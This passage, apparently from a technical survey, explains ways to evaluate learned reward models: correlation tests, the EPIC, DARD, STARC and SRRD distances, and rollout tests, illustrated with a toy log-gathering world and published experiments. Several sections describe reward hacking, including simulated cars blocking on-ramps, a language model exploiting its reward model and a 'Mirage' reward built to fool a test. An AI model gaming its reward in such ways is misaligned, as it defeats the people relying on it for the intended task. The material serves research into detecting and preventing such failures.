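| 100 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Twelve trajectories give 66 pairs, which is enough for a rough ordering in this small world. But the researchers drew the small samples and the full set in the same way, so the comparison measures only sampling noise. If the sampling method never produces a hoarder, neither 12 nor 1,200 trajectories will include one. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including clearly different kinds of behaviour, which they got from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores.

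The more recent *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the coefficient to evaluate rewards learned from preferences between imagined trajectories. It calculates the coefficient over 500 real trajectories with the same starting state, using the true reward in place of a person. The tasks are pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and highway driving. The trajectories come from successive stages of training a policy on the true reward, so they range from poor to good behaviour but may leave out behaviour that only a faulty reward would encourage. In the log world, an agent learning from the true reward might idle or gather slowly, but it would have no reason to hoard.

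Agreement with a ranking can also be the training objective. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) ask people to rate trajectories on a scale such as bad, neutral and good, and then fit a reward whose returns have the same order as the ratings. They prove that if the ratings contain no errors and the model can represent the true reward, the best-fitting rewards are exactly those that order all differently rated trajectories correctly. The method therefore never excludes the true reward, but the ratings can't narrow the set of best-fitting rewards any further. If nobody has rated a hoarder, H(0.5) can belong to that set too, and checking its agreement with the same ratings would add no evidence.

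### Does agreement predict performance after training?

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for the video game Gran Turismo 7 from a short instruction to win races and show good sportsmanship. Training an agent takes a lot of computation, so in each round the language model wrote ten reward functions and the researchers trained agents only on the five with the highest Trajectory Alignment Coefficients. A vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, then compared the agents in pairs, and its preferences were added to the dataset used to calculate the next round's coefficients.

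These preferences were reasonably good. The vision-language model agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, while people agreed with one another 79% of the time.

Ma and colleagues later checked whether the filter had any predictive power. They collected 400 preferences between trained agents and counted how often the preferred agent came from the reward function with the higher coefficient. They repeated the comparison with coefficients calculated from datasets of different sizes. The predictions were clearly better than chance only once the dataset contained about 100 preferences. The main experiment added ten preferences per round over four rounds, so even the last filter was based on only 30. The researchers concluded that the filter had probably contributed little to their results.

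Sampling noise explains much of this. A reward function that ordered every pair at random would have an average coefficient of 0, but with 10 independent pairs the standard deviation would be 0.32, so coefficients around 0.3 would be common. The standard deviation falls to 0.18 with 30 pairs and 0.10 with 100. Pairs that share trajectories aren't independent, so the real noise is larger.

The figure of 100 preferences may be optimistic. The researchers drew the smaller datasets from the same 400 preferences that they used to score the predictions, so larger datasets overlapped more with the test data. Their version of the coefficient also used the average reward over fragments of a race instead of the discounted return, so harmless shaping could change it. They studied only one track and one car, and another task could need quite a different number of preferences.

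Ma and colleagues also compared the generated reward functions with the one used to train GT Sophy, a racing agent that has beaten top human players. Experts had refined Sophy's reward function by hand over a long time. For each generated function, Ma and colleagues calculated the correlation between its rewards and Sophy's, and recorded where its agent finished after a shortened training run. The correlation between similarity to Sophy's rewards and finishing position was −0.177. First place counts as 0 and last place as 19, so the negative sign means that greater similarity went with slightly better results. However, similarity to Sophy's rewards accounts for only about 3% of the variation in finishing position.

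This shows the danger of using a good existing reward as a substitute for the true one. Sophy's reward is only one successful way to express the task, and 3 of the 10 final agents trained on the system's reward functions finished higher on average than Sophy. A low correlation with an existing reward may mean only that the new reward encourages good driving in a different way. This doesn't show that correlation with the *true* reward is useless.

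### Why optimisation breaks a correlation

A correlation describes a particular set of steps, and training an agent on the reward model changes which steps occur.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using correlation with the true reward. The definition starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before it is trained on a reward. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the steps that the base policy takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

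One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars affect the flow of many human drivers. The true reward penalises commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people do, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up while cars on the ramps stood still, and commuting times became extremely long. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the original correlation contained almost no information about what would happen if cars did.

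Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure each reward in units of its standard deviation under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The gains are changes in average reward per step, with later steps discounted. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. To calculate it, we divide the square of each state-action combination's new share of the agent's time by its old share, add up the results and subtract 1. χ² is 0 if the agent's behaviour doesn't change, and 99 if the agent spends all its time on one combination that used to take up 1% of it.

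The proof rescales both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the base policy, the remainder has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing how often each step occurs can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

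The log world shows how tight the limit can be. Suppose an agent starts with three logs and tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to cook. After the meal, it stays in a finished state with a reward of 0. Its discounted time is 1/11 waiting, 1/11 cooking and 9/11 finished. Weighted by these fractions, H(0.5) has a correlation of 0.991 with the true reward.

An agent trained on H(0.5) waits forever. Its average reward under the model rises from 1.18 to 1.50, a gain of 0.10 standard deviations, while its average true reward falls from 0.91 to 0. The share of time spent waiting rises from 1/11 to 1, so χ² is 11 − 1 = 10 and the square root in the formula is about 0.41. Under the theorem, the true reward can therefore fall by at most 0.318 standard deviations, and it actually falls by 0.316.

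A better base policy raises the correlation without making the reward model safer. If the base policy cooks with a probability of 90% at each step instead of 50%, the correlation rises to 0.999, because the steps that H(0.5) gets wrong become rarer. The agent trained on H(0.5) still never cooks. The correlation approaches 1 as the probability approaches 100%, so no threshold below 1 would exclude this failure. If the base policy always cooks at once, the correlation is exactly 1, but the theorem no longer covers an agent that waits, because it applies only to policies that stick to actions the base policy sometimes takes.

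The same formula suggests a safer way to train, which is to subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy's return. With the theorem's recommended penalty, waiting forever scores 0.14 in the log world and tossing the coin scores 1.18, so the agent keeps tossing the coin, which avoids the failure but doesn't improve the agent. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is a world where some other policy is better under both rewards but the bound can't confirm the improvement.

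The penalty was tested in five simulated environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone produced reward hacking. The table gives the median true return over five training runs (higher is better).

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
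| Pandemic lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The third column is strong evidence that a positive correlation doesn't persist under optimisation by default. The last column is less conclusive because it shows the best of several penalty strengths, which a developer couldn't have identified this way without the true reward. For the language model, the researchers used a larger reward model in place of the true reward and found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation.

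The insulin task also shows why χ² has to cover states as well as actions. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes almost the same actions, but over time the small differences add up and the simulated patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Penalising only differences in actions failed to improve on the base policy in this task.

### Interpreting high, low and unstable correlations

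A high correlation between single-step rewards supports a claim about the sampled steps. Extending that claim to a trained agent requires knowing how far the agent's behavior will move from the sample. If an action's share of the agent's time rises from 1% to 100%, the square root in Laidlaw and colleagues' formula is 1.40 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.99, which could outweigh a large gain in the proxy. At 0.999, it is still 0.44. Once an agent exists, the tester can recalculate the correlation on the steps the agent takes. In a task that can end, the tester must also check for a constant added to every step's reward.

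A low correlation between single rewards isn't enough to reject a model, since shaping alone can produce any of the low figures in this section's first table. The tester should remove the shaping and correlate what is left. A low correlation between returns is more serious if the trajectories are complete and share a starting state, because neither shaping nor rescaling can cause it. It means the model gives some of these behaviours different relative values than the true reward does, though its best policy may still be right, as it is for H(0.2).

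The correlation sometimes changes a lot with the sample. The table shows Pearson correlations between single rewards in the log world for four sets of steps, with all steps in a set weighted equally.

| Steps in the sample | H(0.5) | P(3) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.991 | 0.056 |
| Gathering three times, then cooking | 0.997 | −0.944 |
| Waiting with 0, 1, 2 and 3 logs, and cooking | 0.993 | 0.888 |
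| All except cooking | Undefined | Undefined |

When the tester replaces the gathering steps with waiting steps, P(3)'s correlation with the true reward changes from strongly negative to strongly positive, although P(3)'s agent behaves perfectly throughout. H(0.5)'s correlation barely changes, and its agent never cooks. Whether the correlation is stable therefore doesn't show whether the model is good, but a change can show the tester which steps to examine. Here the sign depends on whether the sample includes gathering, and P(3) gives a reward for gathering that it subtracts when the agent cooks. Any one of these figures, reported alone, would mostly reflect the choice of sample.

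## Distances that ignore harmless differences between rewards

Shaping can turn a high correlation between single-step rewards into a negative one without changing the best policy. To avoid this, Gleave and colleagues developed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which converts each reward to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions, and then correlates the two standard forms. EPIC doesn't require training an agent.

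### How EPIC removes shaping

The tester chooses a distribution over states and one over actions, then draws two states S and S′ independently from the first and an action A from the second. With E for the average over these draws, the standard form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)].

The second term uses the average reward for leaving s′, and the third uses the average reward for leaving s. The last term is the same for every step. The formula therefore shapes the reward once more, using each state's average reward as its potential, and then subtracts a constant.

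Suppose R already contains shaping with a potential Φ, whose average over the state distribution is Φ̄. The shaping adds something to each term:

| Term | Added by the shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | −γΦ̄ + Φ(s) |
| −γE[R(S, A, S′)] | −γ²Φ̄ + γΦ̄ |

The right-hand column adds up to 0, so the standard form doesn't change. This works only if S and S′ come from the same distribution, because otherwise their average potentials could differ.

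To apply the formula to the log world, we add a finished state, where the agent stays after the meal with a reward of 0. That makes five states and 25 pairs of present and next state, and we can weight the pairs equally. The table shows the calculation for gathering the third log.

| Reward | This step | Average for leaving 3 logs | Average for leaving 2 logs | Overall average | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
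| True reward | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.44 |
| P(3) | 2.1 | −3.76 | −2.76 | 0.04 | 1.44 |

For the true reward, the last column is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 − 0.9 × 0.4. The two rewards have the same value in this column, although they differ in all the other columns.

EPIC then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ (rho) between the two standard forms over a coverage distribution of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

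distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0 gives 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. Using a correlation also removes differences of scale. The distance is a pseudometric, so it behaves like an ordinary distance except that two different rewards can be at distance 0.

With equal weights on the nine possible steps (the usual eight, plus staying in the finished state), P(3) and P(4) are both at distance 0 from the true reward, although the raw correlation of P(3) with the true reward was only 0.056. H(0.2) is at distance 0.04 and H(0.5) is at 0.10. Both distances look small, but the agent trained on H(0.5) never cooks.

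The distance also depends on how the tester treats the finished state. A model that adds 2 to every step until the meal makes the agent wait forever, and its distance is 0.14. If the tester let the extra 2 continue after the meal, it would be a constant everywhere and the distance would be 0.

An alternative is to search all the equivalent versions of one reward for the one closest to the other reward. Gleave and colleagues tried this on a simple task in which the agent moves along a line. The search gave a distance of 0.58 for a pair of equivalent rewards, and the full set of comparisons took 31 hours. EPIC gave distances below 0.001 for the equivalent pairs and took under two hours.

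### Two rewards with the same best policy

EPIC can also distinguish rewards that produce identical behaviour in the training world. Gleave and colleagues give an example of two rewards on a 3-by-3 grid, Path and Cliff, which are 0.27 apart under EPIC. If every move succeeds, both have the same best policy, so someone who watched an agent trained on each would conclude that the rewards were equivalent. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff changes, and the agent takes the top row, where it receives a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of falling into a cliff with a penalty of 4.

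### The regret bound and its constant K

Let R be the true reward and R̂ the reward model. The regret is the true return that an agent loses by following the best policy for R̂ instead of the best policy for R. Gleave and colleagues proved that

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward. K connects the coverage distribution to the agent's behaviour. For every transition, K times its weight in the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either best policy makes that transition at any given time. If one of these policies is certain to make a transition at some point and that transition has a weight of 1%, K must be at least 100. If the weight is 0, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

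The bound is very loose. In the log world each of the nine steps has a weight of 1/9, so K is 9, and the root mean square of the true reward over those steps is 3.33. For H(0.5) the bound on regret is about 495, although no agent can lose more than 10. The bound falls below 10 only if the distance is under about 0.002, which requires a correlation of more than 0.99999.

The theorem is still useful because it guarantees that regret shrinks to 0 as the distance does, although a distance of 0.10 does not mean a loss of 10%. The guarantee holds for any transition probabilities, as long as the states, actions and discount stay the same and the coverage distribution includes what the agents do.

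### PointMaze and the mirage

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulated task in which the agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They fitted four reward models to synthetic data based on the true reward:

- The regression model learned from the true reward of each transition.
- The preference model learned from comparisons of trajectories.
- Two adversarial models learned from expert demonstrations, using a method that trains a policy to imitate the expert while it fits the reward. One scored only states and the other scored states and actions.

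They also wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, to fool the test. It is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. That state is far from the agent's starting point, on the other side of the wall.

The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, for three coverage distributions. Their transitions come from an agent that acts at random, an expert, or a mixture that switches between the two with a 5% chance at each step.

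| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
| Adversarial, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

The choice of coverage distribution makes little difference for the four learned models. Their order is the same in every column, and no distance changes by as much as a factor of two. The order also matched performance: agents trained on the first two models did far better than agents trained on the adversarial ones. A distance above 707 means a negative correlation. The last adversarial model has a correlation of about −0.6 with the true reward under the mixture, even after EPIC has removed the shaping.

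Mirage appears to be the best model in the table with random coverage and perfect with expert coverage. Its figure of 0.05 with expert coverage matches the one Gleave and colleagues got, because of sampling error, when they measured the true reward against itself. The expert almost never goes near the mirage, so its transitions contain no evidence of the fault. The random agent gets there only occasionally, so the random-coverage figure of 17.0 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 35. Only the mixture of the two exposes the fault, because the expert steps take the agent around the wall and the random steps then take it away from the goal.

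This failure comes from the constant K. The best policy for Mirage goes to the mirage and stays there. If the coverage distribution almost never includes those transitions, K must be enormous, so even a tiny distance gives no useful guarantee.

Bad coverage can also make a good model look bad. In one test, Gleave and colleagues confined a random agent to a tiny square that excluded the goal. The regression model's distance rose to 705, worse than the distances for the preference model and one of the adversarial models, while Mirage's distance was 0.03.

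Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Extremely broad coverage doesn't help, because most of the sampled transitions can't happen. When they drew every part of the present and next state independently, Mirage scored 0.06. The mixture worked, but its designers knew where the mirage was and had an expert trained on the true reward. A tester without that knowledge or such an expert could add trajectories from an agent trained on the reward model, since the bound requires coverage of that agent's behaviour. Training that agent gives up much of EPIC's speed advantage. On the line task, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training a policy for each reward took over four hours.

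### Scores for impossible transitions

EPIC's averages pair every state with every other state, including pairs that never follow each other. This is deliberate because the agent may later be used in a different world. But a learned model has no data about impossible transitions, so its scores for them may be close to arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of such a transition in which a home robot teleports across a room.

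In the log world, the earlier model's only error is a reward of 50 for losing one of three logs, which never happens there. The faulty score is not among the nine steps that EPIC correlates, but it does affect the averages, and the resulting distance is 0.73. This is a false alarm if the agent will stay in the log world, because it cooks as intended there, but the alarm is justified if the agent might move to the damp forest, where logs do rot.

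Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) for the first case. It uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from the present state and the action. DARD has the same four terms as EPIC, but S′ is now a state that could follow s, and a new variable S″ is a state that could follow s′:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S′, A, S″)]

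Shaping still cancels. The last term can include a few impossible transitions, because S″ follows s′ and may not be able to follow S′, but these states are at least close together.

The method was tested on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, the agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, it must move a robotic arm to a target. For each reward, the table gives the distance from the true reward, computed with random coverage and multiplied by 1,000, and the average true return of agents trained on that reward.

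| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Same, but noise on impossible steps | 642 | 0 | 12.2 | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 690 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
| Regression, trained on impossible steps too | 14.4 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 27.3 | 30.9 | 80.4 |
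| Preferences | 697 | 110 | 10.8 | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

The two regression models provide the best evidence for the objection. In Bouncing Balls, including the kinds of transitions that EPIC scores in the training data reduced the EPIC distance from 690 to 14.4, but agents trained on the two models performed about equally well. In Reacher, EPIC places the preference model slightly closer to the true reward than the ordinary regression model, but the agent trained on the preference model earned less than half as much.

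DARD orders those two correctly, but its distances of 49.7 and 63.5 give little indication of how large the gap in returns is. For Bouncing Balls, Wulfe and colleagues chose input features that would make the models unreliable on impossible transitions, so EPIC's error there may be larger than usual.

To use DARD, the tester needs an accurate transition model, and the world must not change much before the agent is used. A learned transition model gave almost the same distances in most cases. With expert coverage in Reacher, however, it made the reward models look closer to the true reward than they were. For example, the regression model's distance was 143 instead of 184. DARD also works badly in tasks such as PointMaze, where all nearby transitions have similar rewards, because subtracting the nearby averages leaves mostly noise. Rewards are this similar when, for example, a robot moves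 in tiny steps and earns slightly more as it approaches its goal.

### Bounds from above and below

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes the third harmless difference, splitting an action's expected reward differently among its possible next states. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that do. STARC stands for Standardised Reward Comparison, and it works in three steps:

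1. Put both rewards in a standard form that removes shaping and differences in how reward is split among next states.
2. Divide each result by a measure of its size.
3. Measure the distance between the two.

The simplest standard form uses the value function V of any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random:

C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

Here S′ is the next state that actually occurs. The formula gives an advantage, like the one Knox and colleagues studied, but measured against the fixed policy instead of the best one.

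In the log world, the fixed policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability, and Euclidean length measures both the size and the distance. Dividing the resulting distance by 2 puts it on the same scale as EPIC.

| Reward model | EPIC | STARC | Does its agent cook? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(3) or P(4) | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| H(0.2) | 0.04 | 0.18 | Yes |
| H(0.5) | 0.10 | 0.56 | No |
| True reward plus 2 per step until the meal | 0.14 | 1 | No |
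| True reward, but 50 for losing one of three logs | 0.73 | 0 | Yes |

In this example STARC, unlike EPIC, separates the agents that cook from those that don't. The fourth model gets the largest possible distance because it exactly reverses the order of policies, so the agent earns more the longer it puts off the meal. H(0.2) has the right best policy but still gets a positive distance because it misranks some worse policies, such as hoarding and idling.

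Skalse and colleagues proved two bounds for every STARC distance. Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another that the reward model rates at least as highly. The true return it loses is at most

U × (best possible true return − worst possible true return) × distance

for some constant U. There is also always at least one such switch that loses at least the same expression with a smaller positive constant L in place of U. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

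The STARC lower bound on regret is consistent with Gleave and colleagues' point that no distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments, because each STARC distance is defined for one environment with known transition probabilities. In their example, the next state is random whatever the agent does. If the reward also ignores the agent's action, all policies earn the same, so the regret is 0 however much two rewards differ. The STARC distance for that environment has a standard form that turns all such rewards into 0, so the distances between them are also 0.

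The choice between EPIC and STARC therefore depends partly on where the agent will be used. STARC assigns a distance of 0 to the model that gives a reward of 50 for losing a log. That distance is correct for the log world but dangerously wrong for the damp forest. A tester who knows the new world's transition probabilities can calculate the STARC distance for that world. EPIC covers worlds that nobody has described yet, but its guarantees are weaker.

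Skalse and colleagues also object that EPIC's bound on the loss scales with the size of the reward's values, ‖R‖, rather than with how much return can differ between policies. Heavy shaping of the true reward would increase ‖R‖, and therefore the bound, without changing the differences in return between policies. They object to DARD because it has no proven regret bound and because impossible transitions can still affect it. In one of their examples, DARD gives a positive distance between two rewards that are 0 on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones.

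One experiment compared 223 distance measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds with 32 states. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, 0.856 for the corresponding version of STARC and 0.873 for another version of STARC. STARC did better, but the gain was moderate, and the worlds were small enough to calculate everything exactly.

Estimates are much less accurate in larger worlds. In Reacher, where states are continuous, Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances by sampling, on a scale from 0 to 2:

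| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the first figure should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues think the first is too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, so noise always adds to the distance. A tester who got 0.90 for a learned model could easily reject it even if it were perfect. Measuring a shaped copy of the true reward alongside the learned model would show how much of the distance is noise.

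### Working from a small sample of transitions

All the calculations so far assume that the tester can score any transition. Sometimes the tester has only a log of past behaviour, which gives rewards just for the transitions it contains. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that such a log may cover only a small fraction of the possible transitions. A 10-by-10 grid has 100 states and so at least 10,000 pairs of present and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions.

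EPIC's averages go wrong when transitions are missing. The usual estimate adds up the rewards for leaving a state and divides by the number of transitions expected, so every missing transition counts as a reward of 0. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* shows this in a world with eight states, where every reward is 1 plus random shaping. The standard form of each step's reward should be 0. Over 1,000 simulations, its standard deviation was 0 with no transitions missing, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

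The paper's own method is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). Five of its seven averages pair states with ones that follow them in the sample:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

S₁ is the set of states that follow s′, and S₂ is the set that follow s. S₃ and S₄ are the starting and next states of the whole sample, S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. The first four terms resemble EPIC's, but shaping no longer cancels in them because the groups of states have different average potentials. The other four terms cancel the shaping that remains. The last two can still pair states with no transition between them in the log, though the log will usually contain some of the transitions they need.

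The paper proves an upper bound on the error that shaping leaves in SRRD. This bound is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that almost no transitions between states and their real successors are missing. It also divides the error by a quantity that grows with the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and EPIC has four, so part of SRRD's advantage may come from how the error is measured.

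The experiments are more convincing. On 20-by-20 versions of a grid world and Bouncing Balls, Nyanhongo and colleagues took separate samples from a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD came closest to 0 at low coverage. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the samples contained less than 10% of all pairs, and EPIC did almost as badly as a raw correlation. A distance that was always near 0 would also pass this test, but in a second experiment a program used the distances to work out which agent had produced a trajectory. SRRD gave smaller distances between rewards from the same agent, and larger distances between rewards from different agents, than the other methods did.

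Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their comparison because it needs a value function. Estimating one can take about as much computation as training a policy, and avoiding that computation was the main reason for comparing rewards directly. But STARC uses the value function of a fixed policy, so the tester can choose a policy that is easy to evaluate.

### A trusted stand-in for the true reward

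Every one of these distances compares two rewards, so a tester who wants to know how far a model is from the true reward needs the true reward, or something known to be close to it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the makers of a benchmark could fit a stand-in to a large set of human data and measure other models against it. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so

distance(model, true reward) ≤ distance(model, stand-in) + distance(stand-in, true reward).

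In the log world, H(0.2) could be the stand-in, at a distance of 0.04 from the true reward. H(0.5) is 0.06 from the stand-in, so it is at most 0.10 from the true reward, which happens to be its actual distance. This limit holds only because all the distances use the same coverage distribution.

Finding out that the stand-in's own distance is 0.04 is difficult because it takes at least some direct queries of the true reward, such as an expensive measurement that the benchmark's makers pay for once. If they instead assume that the stand-in is accurate because it had a lot of data, they can't detect any mistake that runs throughout the data. If people choose logs for the sake of the meal, a large dataset of their choices could produce H(0.2) as easily as a small one, and every later model with the same fault would then have a distance of 0 from the stand-in.

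## Judging a reward model by the behaviour it produces

A distance compares two rewards, so it's of little use to a developer who has only one. Most developers instead train a policy on the reward model and look at what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, because a rollout is a recording of a policy acting in its environment. They note that researchers have used the method since the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning.

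The rollout test needs a reward model, an environment to train in, a training algorithm and a way to judge the trained policy. In a benchmark, the tester calculates the policy's true return and compares it with that of a policy trained on the true reward with the same algorithm. If nobody has written down the true reward, a person has to judge recordings of the policy's behaviour.

Passing this test shows only that training a policy on the reward model, with one algorithm in one environment, produced acceptable behaviour. The reward model may still contain errors that make no difference in that environment. Failing the test doesn't prove the reward model is bad either, since the training may have gone wrong.

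### Bad training or a bad reward?

Reinforcement learning can fail even with a perfect reward, for example when the agent never finds the few steps that earn reward. A low true return therefore doesn't by itself show that the reward model is wrong.

An informal, unfinished project from the 2020 AI Safety Camp, a programme for early-career researchers, ran into this problem. In *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick fitted reward models to ranked recordings of video games with randomly generated levels. The models predicted rankings with decent accuracy, but new policies trained on them played very badly. It was impossible to tell from the bad play alone whether the cause was the reward models, the policy training or a bug.

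Plotting the rewards over time showed that the models gave negative rewards early in a recording and higher ones later, which suggested that they had learned little more than how much time had passed. When Makiievskyi and colleagues fitted the models to the true scores of short snippets instead of rankings of whole recordings, performance improved a lot. This suggests that the original data was part of the problem.

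In a benchmark, a simpler check is to calculate returns under both the reward model and the true reward. The tester compares the trained policy with a reference policy that has a higher true return, such as an expert. If the reference policy also has a higher return under the model, training failed to find a better policy. If the trained policy has the higher return under the model, the model is at fault for ranking the worse policy higher.

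Here are two agents in the log world, both with a true return of 0. The reference policy gathers three logs and cooks.

| Reward model | What the trained agent does | Its return under the model | Reference policy's return under the model | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(3) | Never gathers | 0 | 7.29 | Training |
| H(0.5) | Gathers three logs and hoards them | 12.20 | 9.64 | Reward model |

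The reward model can still be wrong when the check finds a training failure. An agent trained badly on H(0.5) might also never gather, and the check would find a training failure there too, but better training would then produce an agent that hoards.

### How a wrong reward passes

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

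The same thing happens with H(0.2) in the log world. With room for three logs, an agent that holds three gets 10.6 for cooking at once and 0.6 per step for waiting, which adds up to 6 if it waits forever. So it cooks, as it would under the true reward. No rollout in this world would distinguish the two rewards, however long it ran.

Now remove the limit on logs, and suppose that the model extrapolates in a straight line, giving 0.2 per log for any number of logs. An agent with three logs that gathers forever gets 0.6, then 0.8, then 1.0 and so on. The discounted sum is

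0.6/0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9/0.1² = 6 + 18 = 24.

This is more than the 10.6 for cooking. With k logs, gathering forever is worth 2k + 18 and cooking is worth 10 + 0.2k, so the agent never stops gathering. Its true return from the start falls from 7.29 to 0. Equal performance in the original world showed only that the error was too small to matter there.

Raising the limit to six logs is enough to make the agent hoard. With room for five logs, an agent with three gets 9.42 for filling up and hoarding, so it still cooks. With room for six, it gets 10.88, so it hoards. The harmless model P(3) passes in all of these worlds. Even without a limit, it gives an agent with three logs 1 for cooking and −9 for gathering forever.

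A bad reward can also pass because the tester records too little. Luo and colleagues point out that developers commonly check whether a policy's success rate rises during training. In their drawer task, training on the reward model Robometer did raise it, while failures that opened the wrong drawer rose by about as much. The researchers then ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical robot, with 120 trials per row:

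| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a reward | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The success rates of the last two policies differ by 2.5 percentage points, well within the margin of error. A tester who looked only at success rates would conclude that Robometer was about as good as the true measure of success. Their rates of wrong-drawer failures differ much more clearly, by 14.2 points, although the 95% interval is wide, from about 4 to 25 points.

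Counting failures by type also misses mistakes in attempts that count as successes. A robot that opens both drawers counts as a success, so Luo and colleagues separately counted every attempt in the simulator that opened the wrong drawer. Training on Robometer raised the share of these attempts by 15.7 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for training on the simulator's record of success.

### Retraining from scratch

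Many methods train a policy while they fit the reward model. Developers often judge the model by how that policy behaves, but the policy's good behaviour may depend on the sequence of rewards it received during training, most of which came from earlier versions of the model. A stricter test is to freeze the finished model and train a new policy on it from scratch.

In PointMaze, where an agent has to get around a wall, the difference was very large. The table shows average true returns, with values closer to zero being better. Returns for fresh policies are averaged over nine training runs.

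| Reward | Policy trained alongside the model | Fresh policy, same maze | Fresh policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
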